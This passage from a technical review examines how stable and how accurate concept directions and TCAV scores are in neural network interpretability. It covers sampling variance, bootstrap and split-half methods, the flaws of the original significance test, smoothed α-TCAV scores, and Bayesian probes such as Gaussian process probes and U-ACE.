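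The difference in means is also the fastest of the three to compute, and on the tabular data it had the lowest variance for any given computing time. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend it to anyone who needs a stable direction, with as many reference examples as resources allow.

The layer, the scaling of the activations and the penalty all affected the amount of variance, but it still generally declined as N increased. For example, a stronger penalty made logistic regression more stable. The researchers recommend working out how many examples are needed for each new network or layer.

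### What fixed concept examples leave out

The 1/N law measures agreement between researchers who use the same concept pictures. Their directions can all agree and still share the error in those pictures. In the 1,000-dimensional example, the 50 concept examples contribute 20 to V however many reference examples there are. The table keeps these 50 examples and increases only the reference set:

| Reference examples | Cosine between runs, same concept examples | Cosine between runs, new concept examples | Cosine with the truth |
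|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 500 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

If a researcher has unlimited reference data and redraws only the random photographs between runs, as TCAV users commonly do, the runs agree perfectly (cosine 1.00), but their shared direction is about 42 degrees from the true one. The researcher could easily conclude from this agreement that the direction is almost exact. Another researcher with 50 different striped pictures would get a direction 56 degrees from the first researcher's.

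Beyond a few hundred reference examples, adding concept examples therefore improves the estimate far more than adding reference examples. With 5,000 reference examples, another 5,000 would leave the cosine with the true direction at 0.74, while another 50 concept examples would raise it to 0.84. If both kinds are equally hard to collect and vary equally, an even split gives the lowest variance. If one varies more, the best ratio n₁/n₀ is √(tr(Σ₁)/tr(Σ₀)), so the group that varies more gets more examples.

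Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of concept examples in separate experiments, drawing subsets from a common pool. Larger subsets generally gave more stable directions for images, tables, text and CLIP. They add that a large concept set can still be poor if its examples don't represent the concept.

Schnoor and colleagues treat both groups of examples as random, which gives the variance that matters for a claim about stripes in general. Holding the concept examples fixed gives the variance for a narrower claim about these 50 pictures. That would be the right choice if the pictures were the whole concept, for example if a hospital wanted a direction for exactly the scans in its archive.

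### Does the ridge penalty trade accuracy for stability?

Gao and colleagues present the penalty in RAPTOR as a way to balance accuracy and stability, and support this with a theory for probes that have about as many dimensions as examples. In their model, the activation entries are independent and normal with equal variance, and the chance that the concept is present depends on the score along one true direction. The number of examples n and the number of dimensions p grow in a fixed ratio.

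In this limit, two numbers describe the fitted weight vector: α, its length along the true direction, and σ, the length of everything perpendicular to it. Three equations determine α and σ from the ratio n/p, the strength of the signal and the penalty. The cosines are then

cos(v, truth) = α / √(α² + σ²)

cos(v, v′) ≈ α² / (α² + σ²)

The second formula is again the square of the first, assuming that the perpendicular parts of two independent probes are unrelated. Replacing α with ‖Δ‖ and σ with √V gives the formulas for the difference in means, so the same reasoning applies to a trained classifier.

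The probe's accuracy also depends on α and σ, but only through the ratio α/σ. Accuracy and stability both rise with this ratio, so in this model the penalty that makes the probe most accurate also makes it most stable. The penalty matters because it changes the ratio, but a stronger penalty isn't always better, because the ratio can first rise and then fall as the penalty increases.

The experiments described earlier did show a trade-off, at least between methods. The difference in means was more stable than RAPTOR on average but less accurate. The theoretical model probably differs from these experiments because all directions vary equally in it, so the filter and pattern coincide and the penalty affects only the noise. In real activations, a stronger penalty also moves the target towards the pattern, which is easier to estimate but often a worse detector. If this explanation is right, a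 researcher who raises the penalty for stability gets a more precise estimate of a different direction.

The theory has had one test on real data. Gao and colleagues varied the number of training examples in 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer, and compared RAPTOR's accuracy with a prediction based on n/p. The median correlation was 0.90, using the best penalty in each case. This result is encouraging, but the test was not demanding, because each comparison had only six sample sizes and almost any theory predicts that accuracy improves with more data. They also didn't test stability.

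Training examples shared between refits can inflate stability figures such as RAPTOR's. In the 1,000-dimensional case with 50 examples per class, two difference-in-means directions, each fitted after leaving out a random 20% of the examples, would have a cosine of 0.87, compared with 0.38 for directions fitted to independent samples.

### When a stable direction is wrong

All these variances measure spread around a method's own target, which may not be the concept. Write c for the concept's true pattern. The average squared error of a difference in means v is

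average of ‖v − c‖² = ‖Δ − c‖² + V

and only V shrinks as the samples grow.

Suppose that Δ, still of length 5, has a concept part of length 4 and a perpendicular part of length 3 because the concept pictures tend to be brighter. Agreement between runs is still 0.38 with 50 examples per class, 0.86 with 500 and 1 with unlimited data. But the cosine with the concept's own direction is only 0.50 with 50 examples per class and 0.74 with 500, and more data cannot raise it above 0.80.

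In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor and colleagues show this with photographs of birds. They estimated directions for ten bird attributes from 40, 160 or 400 pictures, with 250 redraws each. Some attributes are more common in certain species, so a difference in means over all the pictures partly separates species. For comparison, the researchers calculated a balanced direction by subtracting the means within each species and averaging the differences.

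The variance of the ordinary direction fell roughly as 1/N, as expected. But the error relative to the balanced direction grew slightly with more pictures for some ways of scoring the concept's influence on a class. Less noise made the gap between the two targets easier to see. The researchers conclude that accounting for uncertainty in the estimate can't remove the influence of species from the target.

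The choice of reference examples can also shift the target, and Schnoor and colleagues point out that researchers make this choice rather arbitrarily. As a worst case, they manipulated a direction in ResNet-18 so that the sensitivity scores of three classes moved towards signs they had chosen in advance. They did this in activation space, so the experiment doesn't measure how far an ordinary change of reference photographs would shift the scores.

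When two directions differ, the variance formulas can help to show whether noise or a difference in targets is responsible. Let r₁ be the cosine between independent runs of the first direction and r₂ that for the second. If the errors in the two directions are unrelated, then

cos(v₁, v₂) ≈ cos(Δ₁, Δ₂) × √(r₁ r₂)

In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, two estimates of the "angry" direction from separate groups of speakers had a cosine of 0.65. The cosine between "angry" from one group and "surprise" from another was almost as high, at 0.60. If two estimates of "surprise" also have a cosine of about 0.65, the underlying directions for "angry" and "surprise" have a cosine of about 0.92, so they are almost the same in that model. By contrast, the cosine between two estimates of "sad" was 0.58 higher than the cosine between "sad" and any other emotion.

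The same formula applies to the two "ceiling" directions from ADE20k and Pascal, whose cosine was 0.27. Sampling error alone could explain that figure only if directions from independent runs within each collection also had a cosine of no more than about 0.27. If the cosine within each collection were 0.9, the targets would have a cosine of 0.3, and the two directions would remain more than 70 degrees apart even with more pictures from either collection.

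## Does a stable direction give a stable concept score?

A stable direction is neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable TCAV score. The score depends only on the sign of each input's sensitivity to the concept, so it changes only when some input's sensitivity crosses zero. How often that happens depends on how large the true sensitivities are relative to their noise.

Both cases occur in the 1,000-dimensional example from the previous section. With 50 examples per class, two independent runs gave directions about 67 degrees apart. But the estimation error is spread over 1,000 dimensions, and a sensitivity score depends only on the part along the gradient. For a gradient of length 1, that part has a standard deviation of 0.2. If the gradient has a cosine of 0.2 with the true difference in means Δ, which has length 5, the true sensitivity is 1, five standard deviations above zero, so nearly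 every run gives the correct sign. If the gradient is perpendicular to Δ, the true sensitivity is zero. The sign of the estimate is then random even with 5,000 examples per class, when directions from two runs have a cosine of 0.98.

### When every picture has the same gradient

The last step of many image classifiers is linear, so the zebra score is r·a + b, where a is the vector of activations just before that step and r and b are fixed. The gradient of the score with respect to a is r for every picture. In any one run, a probe trained on these activations gives a single concept direction v, so all the zebra pictures have the same sensitivity, r·v, and the TCAV score is either 0 or 1.

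For a neutral concept, r·Δ is zero and the sign of r·v depends only on sampling error. If the error is symmetric, half of all runs give a score of 1 and half give 0. More training examples bring r·v closer to zero but don't make its sign more predictable, so the variance of the score stays at 1/4, the largest possible for a number between 0 and 1. One researcher could report that the concept counts towards "zebra" in every picture, and another that it does so in none. Scoring more zebra pictures wouldn't help, because r·v has the same sign for all of them.

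At earlier layers the gradient differs between pictures, and usually only some pictures have a true sensitivity near zero. Wenkmann and Garreau call these pictures borderline points. If a share q of the pictures has a true sensitivity of exactly zero, and their estimated sensitivities all change sign together, they add q²/4 to the variance of the score. With q = 10%, that contribution is equivalent to a standard deviation of 0.05.

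If an input's true sensitivity is close to zero but not exactly zero, its estimated sensitivity will eventually have the same sign in nearly every run as examples are added. Suppose the true sensitivity is positive and equal to a fifth of the noise's standard deviation at 100 examples. The estimate is then positive in 58% of runs with 100 examples, and in 98% of runs with 10,000 examples, where the noise is ten times smaller. So if the direction itself stabilizes, only inputs with a true sensitivity of exactly zero can keep the score's variance from falling to zero, though near-neutral inputs can make it fall very slowly.

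### Does the variance level off in practice?

In the experiments with 10 to 300 reference examples, the variances of the direction and of a single picture's sensitivity both fell roughly as 1/N. But Wenkmann and Garreau report that the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant in most settings, which they attribute largely to borderline points.

They fitted curves of the form a/N + b to the variance of the score, as they did for directions. The table converts some of these curves to standard deviations at N = 10 and N = 300.

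| Model and layer | Difference in means | Logistic regression | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, layer 2 | 0.07 → 0.02 | 0.07 → 0.04 | 0.07 → 0.06 |
| ResNet-50, layer 3 | 0.08 → 0.02 | 0.09 → 0.03 | 0.10 → 0.07 |
| BERT, layer 2 | 0.13 → 0.03 | 0.19 → 0.09 | 0.20 → 0.07 |
| BERT, layer 4 | 0.21 → 0.04 | 0.24 → 0.15 | 0.25 → 0.19 |

With the difference in means, the variance of the concept score kept falling. With the other two methods, it levelled off much earlier, most clearly in BERT's layer 4, where the fitted floor for the hinge loss is a variance of 0.037. Borderline points alone could produce that floor only if at least 38% of the inputs had a true sensitivity of exactly zero, which is hard to believe.

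A more likely cause is that the directions themselves hadn't stabilized. The hinge-loss and logistic directions also had a floor in these experiments, while the difference in means had almost none. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the methods have different targets and may therefore have different numbers of borderline points. But it suggests that changing the method can remove much of the noise in the score.

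### Averaging several runs

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging several runs of modest size to get a stable score. The researcher splits R reference examples into s equal groups, fits a direction with each group, and averages the s TCAV scores. If each score has variance c and the groups are independent, the average has variance c/s. In a test with 2,000 random pictures, the variance fell roughly as 1/s. Doubling the number of groups increased the running time by a factor of about 1.5.

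However, c also depends on s, because more groups means fewer examples in each. Putting R/s examples into the fitted curve gives

variance of the average = (a/(R/s) + b) / s = a/R + b/s

Splitting therefore reduces only the floor b. For BERT's layer 4 with 2,000 reference examples, the curves predict that splitting into ten groups would cut the hinge loss's standard deviation from 0.19 to 0.06, while the difference in means would stay at about 0.015. These figures extrapolate well beyond the 300 examples tested, but they suggest that averaging mainly helps methods whose scores have a large floor.

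Splitting also moves the expected score towards 0.5, because a direction trained on a tenth of the data produces more wrong signs than one trained on all of it. Two researchers who use groups of different sizes will therefore get different scores for the same concept, however many groups they average.

### Replacing the sign with a smooth curve

In *α-TCAV*, published in May 2026, Schnoor and colleagues instead recommend using all the data for one direction and no longer counting signs. They replace each input's 0 or 1 with Φ(αS), where S is the input's sensitivity and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and average the results over the class. Φ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, with Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) = 0.84 and Φ(2) = 0.98. Kim and colleagues had already noted that a score could depend on the size of the sensitivities.

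The number α sets how steep the curve is. With a very large α, the score is almost the ordinary TCAV score, and with α near zero, every input scores about 0.5. An input with a sensitivity of exactly zero always scores 0.5, whereas it counts as negative in the ordinary score.

Suppose that S would vary between repeated samples, normally, with mean m and variance σ². The expected score is then

average of Φ(αS) = Φ(αm / √(1 + α²σ²))

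This follows because Φ(αS) is the chance that a standard normal variable Z is below αS. The difference αS − Z is normal with mean αm and variance 1 + α²σ², and the formula gives the chance that it is positive.

The formula leads to two choices of α. The first reproduces the average of s runs. Each of those runs has 1/s of the data, so its sensitivity has variance sσ² and is positive with probability Φ(m/(σ√s)). Setting the two expressions equal gives

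α* = 1 / (σ√(s − 1))

The true sensitivity m cancels, so the match holds for every input. The variance is never larger than that of the s runs. Given S from all the data, the sensitivity from a single group is normally distributed with mean S and variance (s − 1)σ², so it is positive with probability Φ(α*S). The smooth score is therefore the average of the s signs over all the ways the data could have been grouped, so it removes only the noise from grouping.

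The second choice is α† = 1/σ. The score Φ(S/σ) is then the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, if we considered all values of m equally likely before observing the data.

The table shows what the normal model predicts for one input. Each cell gives the expected score and its standard deviation across repeated samples. The first column gives the true sensitivity as a multiple of σ.

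| True sensitivity | Sign, one direction | Signs, ten runs | α* for ten runs | α† |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 ± 0.50 | 0.50 ± 0.16 | 0.50 ± 0.13 | 0.50 ± 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.98 ± 0.15 | 0.74 ± 0.14 | 0.74 ± 0.10 | 0.92 ± 0.13 |
| 4 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 0.90 ± 0.10 | 0.90 ± 0.06 | 1.00 ± 0.01 |

Averaging ten runs greatly reduces the score's noise for a neutral input. At a true sensitivity of 2σ, it hardly reduces the noise but lowers the expected score from 0.98 to 0.74. At 4σ, it makes the score noisier than using a single direction would. The smooth score with α* keeps the same averages and reduces the variance by about a third for a neutral input and by more for the others.

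The first row is the same at every sample size because σ shrinks as the data grow, and α* and α† grow to match. For a neutral input, the α† score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, however much data there is. Smoothing makes the variance of a neutral input's score fall as 1/N only if α stays fixed.

### How well did smoothing work on real pictures?

The first version of *α-TCAV*, which used a logistic curve instead of Φ, compared the scores in ResNet-50. Schnoor and colleagues used the difference in means for dotted, striped and zigzagged textures, with a budget of 1,000 random examples, 2 to 50 groups, and 50 repeats. Computing a smooth score took about 2 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for the average of 50 runs.

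Typical sensitivities were about 0.001 in layer 2 and 0.01 in layer 4, so the researchers divided them by their root mean square to put them on a common scale for a fixed α. With α = 1, the variance in layer 2 was 8% to 13% of the multi-run average's variance. But part of this stability comes from moving all the scores towards 0.5, since the logistic function gives a sensitivity of typical size a score of only 0.73 or 0.27, depending on its sign. With α = 3, the average stayed close to the multi-run score and the variance fell moderately. The α† score was further from 0.5 than the multi-run average but also varied more.

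In another experiment, the variance of the smooth scores fell roughly as 1/N as the total budget N increased, while the variance of the ordinary score stayed about constant. The ordinary score always used directions from 50 examples, but the smooth scores used all the data, so the experiment can't show that a sign-based score would have stayed noisy with the same data.

The researchers also estimated σ from how much the sensitivities varied between test pictures, but the theory requires how much one picture's sensitivity would vary between repeated samples. If the direction is almost exact and a picture's sensitivity is above zero by half the spread between pictures, the probability that its true sensitivity is positive is nearly 1, but the score with the wrong σ is only about 0.69. The α† score in this experiment was therefore not the probability it was meant to be. The current version of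 the paper calibrates each input separately, which is necessary because σ depends on the input's gradient.

### "No influence" or "not known"?

The meaning of a score near 0.5 depends on α. With α†, it means the data don't determine the sign. No input can consistently have an α† score near 0.5, because a neutral input's score falls between 0.4 and 0.6 in only 20% of runs. In 10% of runs, it is below 0.05 or above 0.95, so a single confident score is weak evidence when a researcher has tested many inputs or concepts.

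With a fixed α and plenty of data, the score approaches Φ(αm), so a stable score near 0.5 limits how large the true sensitivity can be. A score between 0.46 and 0.54, for example, means that the true sensitivity is less than about 0.1/α in either direction. Whether that counts as "no influence" depends on the units of the output. A researcher can get a stable 0.5 for any concept by making α small enough, so low variance can't justify the choice of α.

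The average of many runs mixes the two meanings. If the researcher splits the data into 50 groups, an input with a true sensitivity of 2σ has an expected score of 0.61, although all the data together would usually determine its sign. The score is near 0.5 because a fiftieth of the data is too little to determine the sign reliably. The average over a class can also be near 0.5 because half the zebra pictures have clearly positive sensitivities and the other half clearly negative ones.

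Whether the α† score can be read as a probability also depends on the statistical model. S is plausibly normal with the difference in means, because the sensitivity is then a difference between two averages. Wenkmann and Garreau's theorem supports normality for logistic regression with many reference examples. The assumption that all values of m are equally likely is harder to defend, since most concepts probably have little to do with most classes. If true sensitivities are instead normal around zero with variance σ², an estimate of 2σ gives a probability of 0.92, rather than 0.98, that the true value is positive.

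The probability also accounts only for the sources of noise included in σ. If σ reflects only the variation from drawing new reference examples, the probability applies only to these 50 striped pictures, and no choice of α makes it account for spurious correlations.

The two recommendations have different aims. Wenkmann and Garreau want a sign-based score that changes little from run to run, and averaging is a reasonable way to get one from a hinge-loss classifier. Schnoor and colleagues want to use the data efficiently, and their argument against splitting it is sound under the normal model. With the difference in means, it is better to fit one direction to all the data. A researcher can then use α† to check whether the sign is settled, and the sensitivities themselves to check whether the effect is large.

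### The original significance test

Kim and colleagues introduced repeated runs for a different purpose, to reject meaningless directions. They compare the average TCAV score of s runs, typically 500, with 0.5 in a two-sided t-test:

t = (average score − 0.5) / (standard deviation of the scores / √s)

They also halve the significance threshold as a Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses. With a threshold of 0.05, the p-value must then be below 0.025. With hundreds of runs, this requires a t above about 2.2 or below about -2.2.

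The denominator of t shrinks as the number of runs grows, whatever the concept. If the average is 0.52 and the standard deviation is 0.15, then t is 0.4 with 10 runs and 3.0 with 500. The same small deviation from 0.5 becomes significant only because there were more runs. Hardly any concept has an expected score of exactly 0.5, so with enough runs almost every concept passes the test.

A meaningless concept can pass too, because each run draws new reference pictures but keeps the same concept pictures. For example, with the linear output layer again, the "concept" could be 50 random photographs. By chance, their average activation differs slightly from the average of all photographs, and this difference is the same in all 500 runs. If each run uses 50 new reference pictures and the averages are normally distributed, the expected TCAV score is Φ(z), where z is a standard normal number that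 depends only on the 50 concept pictures. The expected score is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With 500 runs, the test rejects 0.5 when the average score is below about 0.45 or above about 0.55, so about 90% of these meaningless concepts pass.

The problem is worst at the linear layer, because its scores are all 0 or 1, but the shared error from the concept pictures affects every layer. The t-test treats the 500 runs as 500 independent pieces of evidence about the concept, although they all use the same 50 pictures.

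A null test with random concept sets avoids this problem. The researcher repeats the whole analysis with many sets of 50 random photographs in place of the striped ones, and counts how many of their average scores are at least as far from 0.5 as the average for stripes. In the linear example, an average must be below 0.025 or above 0.975 to be among the most extreme 5%. More runs per set would make each average more precise, but a meaningless concept would be no more likely to pass the test.

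## How can the uncertainty of a direction be measured?

A null test shows whether a concept's score is more extreme than chance would produce, but not how precise the score is or how far the direction would move with new examples. Several methods measure these uncertainties, and they cover different sources of variation. None can reveal a spurious correlation, because they all measure how much the probe's estimate varies, not whether it reflects the concept.

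### A formula for the difference in means

For one input's sensitivity, the difference in means allows an ordinary textbook interval. Let g be the gradient of the output at that input. The dot product of g with an average is the average of the dot products, so

g · v = (average of g · a over concept examples) − (average of g · a over reference examples)

The procedure is:

1. Compute g for the input.
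2. Take the dot product of g with every stored activation, which leaves one number per example.
3. Calculate the variance of these numbers among the n₁ concept examples (s₁²) and among the n₀ reference examples (s₀²).
4. Report g · v ± 1.96 √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀), an approximate 95% interval.

For the striped pictures in GoogLeNet, this takes 240 numbers instead of a covariance matrix with 10 billion entries. In the 1,000-dimensional example, with 50 examples per class and a gradient of length 1, the standard error is 0.2, so an estimated sensitivity of 1 has an interval from about 0.6 to 1.4. The α† score of Schnoor and colleagues also uses this standard error as the σ for each input.

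The interval accounts for the sampling of both concept and reference examples. If the claim is only about these 50 concept pictures, the researcher drops the term s₁²/n₁. If the examples come in matched pairs, the standard error is the standard deviation of the within-pair differences in g · a, divided by the square root of the number of pairs.

The interval applies to the unscaled v. Scaling v to length 1 introduces a bias, because noise makes the estimated vector longer. In the example, v has a length of about 8.1 instead of 5, so a true sensitivity of 0.20 per unit of length is estimated as about 0.12. The sign doesn't change, but a concept with few examples will seem to have less influence than an equally important one with many.

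A similar shortcut gives the precision of the whole direction. The total variance V needs only the variance of each activation entry, and the squared length of v is on average ‖Δ‖² + V. Therefore

cos²(v, Δ) ≈ 1 − V/‖v‖²

In the example, this is 1 − 40/65 = 0.38, so the cosine with the true direction is about 0.62. If the right-hand side is zero or negative, the direction can't be distinguished from noise using the data. The approximation is again poor when a few directions carry most of the variance.

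Trained classifiers have no equally simple formula. In principle, the theorem by Wenkmann and Garreau could be used to compute an interval for a ridge-penalised logistic probe, but the interval would cover only the uncertainty due to the reference examples and would need many of them. Without a penalty, the textbook standard errors for logistic regression fail on separable data, because they are computed from the curvature of the loss at its minimum and the loss has no minimum. This was the case for the 148 probes that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained. For most classifiers, the practical option is to refit the probe.

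### Refitting on resampled examples

The bootstrap works with any probe:

1. Draw n₁ concept examples at random from the n₁ available, allowing repeats, and n₀ reference examples in the same way.
2. Refit the probe and recompute the quantity of interest, such as a sensitivity or a TCAV score.
3. Repeat about 1,000 times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The interval covers the same sampling error as the formula, plus the variation from any choice that the researcher repeats in each round, such as the penalty, the layer or the random seed. If the researcher chooses the penalty once and keeps it for every round, the interval leaves out that variation.

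The bootstrap also gives an interval for a TCAV score. The formula isn't enough for this because all the zebra pictures share one estimated direction, so their errors aren't independent and a researcher can't combine their separate intervals as if they were. For a single input, the share of bootstrap rounds with a positive sensitivity is close to Φ(S/σ), which gives an approximate α† score for classifiers that have no formula for σ.

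A resample of 50 examples drawn with replacement contains only about 32 different ones. A maximum-margin classifier ignores duplicates, so each round effectively fits 64% of the data. Duplicates can also end up in both the training set and the validation set, which makes validation accuracy too high. Splitting the original examples first and resampling within each part prevents this overlap.

#### Resampling whole groups

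Examples that share a speaker, a template or a source document aren't independent, so the researcher should resample whole groups, a procedure called the *cluster bootstrap*. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics* (Gangloff, 2026) uses it for difference-in-means directions for mathematical concepts. One analysis covers 520 pairs of related structures, such as fields and rings, but only 97 distinct structures. Pairs that share a structure depend on the same texts, so Gangloff resamples structures and recomputes the result on the pairs between them. Resampling single pairs would make the intervals too narrow.

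In the earlier example of 500 recordings by five speakers, the variance of the mean is about 0.10 if the total variance is 1. Resampling single recordings gives an estimate of about 0.002, which makes the interval roughly seven times too narrow. Resampling speakers corrects most of this error, but with only five speakers the standard error is still about 11% too small on average, and the interval is unstable.

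#### Why resampled directions agree too well

When there are many dimensions, the average cosine between the resampled directions and the original estimate is a misleading summary of stability. In the 1,000-dimensional example with 50 examples per class, this average is about 0.79, but the cosine between the estimate and the true direction is only 0.62.

The bootstrap adds noise to an estimate that is already noisy. Sampling error makes up 40 of the estimate's squared length of 65, and resampling adds about 40 more. The resampled direction therefore has a cosine of √(65/105) with the estimate, as if all 65 were signal. The table shows results for other amounts of data.

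| Examples per class | True difference | Resampled directions with the estimate | Estimate with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | None | 0.71 | No true direction |
| 10 | Length 5 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 50 | Length 5 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| 500 | Length 5 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

Even when the two groups don't differ at all, the bootstrap cosine is 0.71. A researcher who reports a cosine of 0.75 as evidence of stability may have found almost nothing. With 50 or more examples per class, a bootstrap cosine c can be corrected approximately:

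cosine with the truth ≈ √(2 − 1/c²)

For c = 0.79, this gives 0.63, which is close to the right answer. Like the cosine formulas, the correction assumes that the errors spread over many dimensions. A sensitivity needs no such correction, because resampling correctly reproduces the spread along any single fixed gradient.

Scoring a training example with a direction computed from it also counts the example's noise twice. Gangloff points out that if a text t is one of the n texts in a concept's average, the dot product of its activation a(t) with the direction contains ‖a(t)‖²/n, which inflates the score even for random activations. In the example, the two groups' average scores differ by 65 on the training examples and by 25 on new ones. Gangloff avoids this inflation by recomputing the concept's direction without each text before scoring that text.

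### Comparing two halves of the data

Splitting the data avoids the overlap between an estimate and its resamples:

1. Divide the concept examples into two random halves, and the reference examples too.
2. Fit one direction to each half and compute the cosine r between them.
3. Repeat with many random splits and take the average or median of r.
4. Calculate 2r/(1 + r), the *Spearman–Brown formula*, to estimate the cosine between directions from two independent samples of the full size.
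5. Take the square root to estimate the cosine between the full-sample direction and the true one.

In the example, each half has 25 examples per class, so V doubles to 80 and r is 25/105, or 0.24. The formula gives 0.38, and its square root is 0.62. Both agree with the values calculated from the known truth.

For the difference in means, a little algebra shows why the formula works. With half the data, r = ‖Δ‖²/(‖Δ‖² + 2V), and then

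2r/(1 + r) = ‖Δ‖²/(‖Δ‖² + V)

which is the expected cosine between two full-size runs. Researchers in other fields use the same two steps for correlations. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) splits survey respondents 1,000 times and takes the square root as the highest correlation that a noise-free prediction could reach with the human results. *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (2026) corrects each of 10,000 splits and reports the median. There the correction hardly mattered, raising the average similarity from 0.956 to 0.977. It matters much more when the halves agree poorly, as in the example.

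The formula also works for units smaller than a half. If the differences from two single pairs of examples have an average cosine of r, the expected cosine between directions from two sets of k pairs is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). For r = 0.03 and k = 100, this is 0.76.

#### What the formula assumes

Four assumptions matter:

- **The variance doubles when the sample is halved.** This is exact for the difference in means. It can fail for a trained probe whose variance has a floor.
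- **Both halves have the same target as the full sample.** With a fixed ridge penalty, halving the data doubles the effective penalty and moves the target towards the pattern. Halving the penalty λ as well avoids this for ridge regression.
- **The errors in the two halves are unrelated.** The halves must not share examples, speakers or templates.
- **The errors are spread over many dimensions.** Otherwise r varies a lot from split to split. Averaging over splits helps, but 1,000 splits of one dataset are still one dataset.

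Reusing the reference examples is an easy way to break the third assumption. In the 1,000-dimensional example, comparing both halves of the concept set with the same 50 reference examples raises r from 0.24 to 0.53 and the corrected estimate of the cosine with the true direction from 0.62 to 0.83.

Shared sources also make the directions for two concepts look more similar than they are. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, roughly a third of the apparent similarity between two emotion directions came from using the same speakers for both. Building each direction from a separate half of the speakers avoids this problem.

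Split halves also provide a baseline for comparing two directions. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) compares two difference-in-means directions, one for the size of the penalty for missed cases and one for the size of the penalty for false alarms. It splits the patients into two halves, estimates the same direction in each, and uses the cosine between those estimates, instead of 1, as the ceiling for the cosine between the missed-case and false-alarm directions. If the directions being compared are fitted to all the patients, the half-sample cosine is too low a ceiling and needs the Spearman–Brown correction.

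The corrected cosines can also serve as r₁ and r₂ in the earlier formula for telling noise from a difference in targets. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses the equivalent formula for correlations between models' patterns of errors under irrelevant context. On one benchmark, the factor √(r₁r₂) was at least 0.75, so a true correlation of 0.30 would be measured as at least 0.22. Dividing by this factor to estimate the true value is risky when r₁ and r₂ are low, because a small error in the factor then changes the result a lot.

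Two halves of a dataset can agree closely on a direction that a new dataset would not reproduce. *Directional coherence and effect magnitude in single-cell CRISPR perturbation responses* (2026) calculates split-half cosines for the average change in cells after researchers perturb a gene, and describes them as a check on sampling precision only. A stricter check compared different guide molecules that target the same gene. After adjustment for effect size, a measure of how consistently the cells changed had almost no correlation with agreement between guides (0.006 across 104 genes, 95% interval −0.22 to 0.23). For probes, the stricter check would be to train again on a second collection of pictures or a newly written set of prompts and compare the directions.

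### Bayesian probes

Bayesian methods start with a prior distribution over probes and update it with labelled examples. The updated distribution can give intervals without refitting.

#### Gaussian process probes

*Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) models the probability that an input has the concept. The prior distribution of this probability is Beta(ε, ε) at every activation. A positive example changes the distribution at its activation to Beta(ε + s, ε), and a negative one changes it to Beta(ε, ε + s), where s is the weight of an example.

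To extend this from the examples to other inputs, the method uses a linear score:

f(a) = W · ψ(a), probability = 1/(1 + e^(−f(a)))

Here ψ(a) is the activation with a 1 appended, scaled to a fixed length, and W is a random weight vector with a normal prior. Approximating the Beta distributions with normal ones on a logarithmic scale makes the updated distribution of W normal too, with an exact formula. The main computation is inverting two matrices with one row and one column per example, so 100 examples require two 100 × 100 matrices, regardless of the number of dimensions.

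All but the last entry of W form a concept direction, so one could use this distribution to calculate an interval for a sensitivity. The interval's width would depend on the prior, because with 100 examples in 1,000 dimensions, at least 900 directions are perpendicular to every example, and along these the distribution is still the prior. The width would also depend on s, which Wang and colleagues set to 5, giving each label the weight of five ordinary observations.

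Their own experiments are about predicted labels. They separate two kinds of uncertainty:

- *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from having too few relevant examples. The probe doesn't determine the probability well.
- *Aleatory* uncertainty comes from a fuzzy concept. The probability may be well determined but close to 0.5.

Olives illustrate the difference between uncertainty about whether a concept applies and uncertainty about the probe's estimate. About 60% of people call an olive a fruit, and the probe gave a 57% probability that it is one, with high confidence in that figure. The researchers also invented a concept, "blicket", and gave the probe an olive in a martini glass as an example. The probe then gave a 91% probability that an olive on a tree is a blicket, but with very low confidence.

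Wang and colleagues tested this on artificial pictures of coloured shapes. They made concepts fuzzy by changing some positive labels to negative, so that each positive picture kept its label with a probability of 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They compared the Gaussian process probe with a bootstrap of 100 logistic probes. At every sample size, the Gaussian process probe's predictions correlated better with the true probabilities. When the true probability was 50%, the bootstrap gave extreme predictions with 8 or more examples. Its apparent uncertainty was also lower with 2 examples than with more.

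A likely reason is that logistic probes can separate almost any labelling when there are few examples and many dimensions, so each refit gives probabilities near 0 or 1 even when the labels are partly random. This is evidence against using a bootstrap of such probes to judge how fuzzy a concept is, but the experiment didn't measure how well the bootstrap estimates a direction's sampling error.

The Gaussian process probe did about as well as a linear probe in ordinary detection, and both needed as few as 10 examples for colours. The Gaussian process probe's uncertainty separated real pictures from random noise about as well as the best specialised methods, though random noise is easy to detect.

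#### U-ACE

Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, simultaneously estimate how important many concepts are to a class. Their method, U-ACE, describes each concept in words, so it needs no example pictures of the concept. It then uses CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to score how well each picture matches that description.

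For each concept k, the method looks for a direction in the network under study whose scores match CLIP's across the pictures. The best match it can find, as a cosine, is cos(αₖ). If θₖ is the angle between the picture and the text in CLIP, the concept's strength m in a picture and the error s of that strength are

m = cos(θₖ) cos(αₖ), s = sin(θₖ) sin(αₖ)

A concept that the network doesn't encode has a poor match, so its strength shrinks and its error grows. U-ACE then predicts the class score from all the strengths by linear regression. The weight of concept k has a normal prior around zero with variance λ/εₖ², where εₖ is the concept's average error. This is ridge regression with a separate penalty for each concept, which pushes the weights of concepts with large errors towards zero. The regression gives a mean and a standard deviation for every weight, and U-ACE ranks concepts by the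 ratio of the two.

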